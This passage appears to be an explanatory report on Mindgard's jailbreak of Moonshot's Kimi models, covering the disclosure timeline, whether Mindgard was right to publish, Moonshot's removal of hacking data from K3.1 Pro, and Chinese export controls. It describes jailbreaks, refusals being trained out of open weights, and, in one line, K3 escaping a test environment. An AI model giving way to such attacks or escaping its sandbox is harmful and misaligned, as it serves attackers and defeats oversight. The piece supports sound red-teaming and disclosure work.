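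A fault unique to Moonshot is the least convincing explanation. Models from DeepSeek, Google and xAI have had comparable failures, and Moonshot's K2.6 scored about as well as Claude on the usual tests. Moonshot does seem to be behind Anthropic and OpenAI in protecting its models against determined attackers. Measuring the gap would require running the same attacks on Kimi, Claude and GPT through the companies' public services.

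Open weights make the problem harder to contain, but they don't explain why it occurs. The tests show no consistent difference in refusals between open-weight and closed models that nobody has tampered with. A difference appears when a model runs outside its developer's service, because the developer's filters outside the model no longer apply and the new owner can remove the refusals. Of the worries people have raised about Kimi, this one most sets it apart from Claude or GPT.

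The evidence best supports a weakness common to language models, though they may not all be equally weak. Trained refusals have failed in models from every major developer in these comparisons. Tech Against Terrorism has also recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI helped with terrorism, extremism or mass violence, involving at least 11 different tools. Those cases don't establish that a safeguard failed each time or that the attacker needed the help, but they make it hard to blame a single company.

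The test results support Garraghan's description of the flaw as "fundamental" if he meant that no developer has yet made a model's own refusals fully reliable. If he meant that companies can do little about it, FAR.AI's results are strong evidence against him. Every weakness FAR.AI found was of a known type for which a defence already exists, and it estimated that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were far more expensive to jailbreak than xAI's and Google's. Mindgard sells security testing, so it benefits when customers believe that the problem is everywhere. Customers have good reason to believe that here, and to ask why some companies protect their models so much better than others.

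## What did Moonshot do after the warning, and what could it do?

Mindgard says it warned Moonshot in July 2026 and heard nothing until September, after the BBC had asked Moonshot for comment. The table gives the main dates. Only HuffPost Korea gives the date of the tests.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Moonshot launches K3 on its own service |
| 20 July | Mindgard tests the Kimi models |
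| 23 July | UK AISI and CAISI report that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks |
| 27 July | Mindgard emails Moonshot, and Moonshot releases K3's weights |
| About 3 August | Mindgard follows up |
| 12 September | Mindgard publishes its blog post |
| September | The BBC approaches Moonshot, which then contacts Mindgard |
| 29 September | The BBC reports that Moonshot is conducting an internal review |
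| 23 October | Moonshot launches K3.1 Pro |

### From the first email to the review

Moonshot had promised K3's weights by 27 July and met that date, according to Forkast. Mindgard sent its first email the same day, so Moonshot could hardly have investigated and fixed the problem before releasing the weights. It could have postponed the release, but only if somebody had read the email in time and taken it seriously.

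If HuffPost Korea has the test date right, Mindgard waited a week before emailing Moonshot. It may have needed that week to check its results, but an earlier, less complete email would have reached Moonshot while K3's weights were still private.

Moonshot had an earlier public warning, though only about hacking. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings and mentioned the planned release date. Moonshot kept to that date and released the weights four days after the findings came out.

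Mindgard says Moonshot did not respond until the BBC approached it. The BBC's report, as reposted by Albanian Daily News, does not say whether Moonshot disputes this, where Mindgard sent its emails, or how much they explained. Moonshot may have overlooked the warning or started work without replying. When it did reply, it asked for more details, which suggests that it had not yet reproduced the jailbreak.

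Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside input "as a key pillar for building better and safer AI". That is hard to reconcile with its failure to answer two emails. A company that wants outsiders to report problems needs someone to read the reports, and a short acknowledgement would have taken minutes.

Moonshot has said little publicly about its review, including who is conducting it and when it will end. No outcome was public by early December 2026, more than two months after the BBC's report. Moonshot could usefully report whether it has reproduced the jailbreak, what it has changed, and whether other users have obtained similar answers. It could check for similar answers if it keeps records of users' conversations.

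### What Moonshot can fix and what it cannot recall

Mindgard almost certainly jailbroke K3 Swarm through Moonshot's own service, where Moonshot can still change almost everything. It could add a classifier, or make an existing one stricter, without retraining the model. It could also limit the tools K3 Swarm's sub-agents may use, or suspend the feature during the review. For K2.6, Moonshot could check how well it isolates the computers that run the model's code. Better refusal training would take longer, because Moonshot would have to make sure the model didn't start refusing ordinary requests.

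None of these changes would reach copies of K3 already downloaded. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot released K3 under a restrictive licence. The licence might give Moonshot grounds to sue a company that openly broke its terms, but it would do little to deter a criminal running a private copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes UK AISI's warning that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

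Testing is therefore especially valuable before the weights come out. Moonshot offered K3 on its own service for 11 days before releasing the weights. It left a similar gap for K3.1 Pro, whose weights were available by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Outside testers have little time in 11 days to find and report a serious weakness, and the developer has even less to fix it. A gap of two or three months would delay the benefits of open weights, but the developer could then act on a warning like Mindgard's before the release.

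### Was Mindgard right to publish?

Security researchers who find a software flaw usually warn the developer privately, allow time for a fix and then publish, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. They set a deadline because a developer that could postpone publication forever would have little reason to hurry. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally allows 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally allows 45.

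Mindgard published 47 days after its first email. That is towards the short end of normal practice, but reasonable when a developer has not answered two messages. If Moonshot had replied and asked for more time, Mindgard would have had a good reason to wait.

Garraghan defended the decision by saying that Mindgard had informed Moonshot and was withholding key details of the jailbreak. The warning gave Moonshot a chance to act before the public knew, and withholding the details made the jailbreak harder to copy.

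A remaining objection is that publicity can attract imitators even if they don't learn the method. Jailbreaking can take a lot of persistence, and people are more likely to persist when they know somebody else has succeeded. Mindgard also named the models and some of the harmful subjects, so would-be attackers know where to try.

This objection has some merit, but the publicity probably added little to what such people already knew, because researchers had been publicly reporting jailbreaks of leading models for years. The news was more useful to businesses running K2.6, which could isolate the model from their internal networks once they knew about the risk.

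The best argument for publishing is that, by Mindgard's account, Moonshot did not reply to its private emails but made contact because of the prospect of a BBC story. Moonshot might eventually have acted without press attention, but its users would have had no way of knowing whether it had.

Researchers often publish the full details of a software flaw once most users have installed the fix. But Kimi's weights are open, and downloaded copies may never get a fix, so a jailbreak that works on them could remain useful to criminals for years. Mindgard therefore has a good reason to keep the method from the public permanently, while sharing it with Moonshot and government testers.

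On the available evidence, Mindgard was right to publish the existence of the problem and to hold back the method.

### Removing hacking data from K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's clearest public safety measure since the warning was to remove cyber-related data from K3.1 Pro's training. The company said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", ChinaTechNews.com reported. Maier called this part of the announcement frank and unusual for a model launch.

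Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, while removing material from the training data tries to prevent the model from learning it. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because someone who trains away the refusals would still have to find the removed material and teach it to the model.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this idea for biological weapons. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some, they first used automated filters to remove training text about subjects that could help someone make such weapons. They then checked whether the filtered models lacked the knowledge and whether further training could restore it.

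The filtered models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as well as models protected by existing methods that developers apply after the main training. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the conversation, for example through a search tool. Removing data is therefore less effective for an agent that can search the web, and the agent would still need other safeguards.

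Moonshot's measure was less thorough. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so removing data from that training could not erase what K3 had already learned about hacking. K3 also has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and a much larger model may be better at working out missing facts from related material.

Moonshot's cuts made K3.1 Pro worse at hacking than it might have been, but the model was still far better at it than K3. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for K3. With the cuts, the model failed twice as many tasks, 19% instead of 9.5%.

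Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models, which fits its stated aim of not extending the frontier. Moonshot can meet that aim and still give everyone skills that previously existed only in models with company filters. It argues that open models also help organisations find weaknesses in their own software, including older systems that get little attention. This is a real benefit, and a reason a developer might not want to remove every hacking skill.

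No source links the change to Mindgard's findings. Moonshot had other reasons to worry about hacking, including the British and American assessment in July and K3's escape from a test environment in August. The change covers only cyber, so it does nothing about biological weapons, sarin or assassinations. FAR.AI still manipulated K3.1 Pro into helping with chemical and biological attacks.

### Export controls and prosecution

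On 16 October, a week before Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, the Chinese government proposed new controls on technology exports. The draft covers 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). It would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as systems that write and modify malicious software on their own.

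The draft controls would not have prevented what Mindgard reported. They exclude access through websites, apps and the interfaces that let other software use a model, so foreigners could keep using Kimi on Moonshot's service. They also exclude technology already made public through open-source releases, which should include the weights of K2.6 and K3. The controls could apply to a future Kimi model if releasing it abroad transferred a restricted technology, although the ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports.

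Export controls also regulate what leaves China, not how well a model refuses requests, so a developer could comply fully and still release a chatbot worldwide that anyone could jailbreak. The draft would ban exporting certain techniques for modifying disease-causing microbes, but that ban covers laboratory technology, not a model's answers. Public consultation on the draft ran until 15 November. Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October, while they wait for the final rules.

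Alan Woodward, the Surrey professor, doubts that international regulation can keep up with AI. "It's taken us decades to agree on the format of telephone numbers", he told the BBC. China and the United States began cooperating in September, according to AsiaOne, by setting up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents involving advanced AI, but neither sets a shared rule on what models must refuse.

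Woodward and Garraghan want countries to prosecute more of the people who misuse AI, and countries could do much of this without new AI laws. Planning a murder or making a chemical weapon is already a crime, whether or not a chatbot helped. Police can also sometimes step in before an attack, as when they arrested a doctor in Gujarat accused of trying to make poison.

Prosecution depends on finding the person, which is easier when they use a company's service. Moonshot may have account details and a record of the conversation, but police in another country would need its cooperation or that of the Chinese authorities to get them. A person running a downloaded copy leaves no such record with Moonshot, so investigators would need other evidence, such as purchases or the person's computer. The threat of prison is also unlikely to deter an attacker who expects to die.

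A ban on jailbreaking itself would cover Mindgard's researchers as well as criminals, and could discourage the people most likely to report a failure. Lawmakers could instead ban jailbreaking with intent to cause harm, which would still allow red-teaming.
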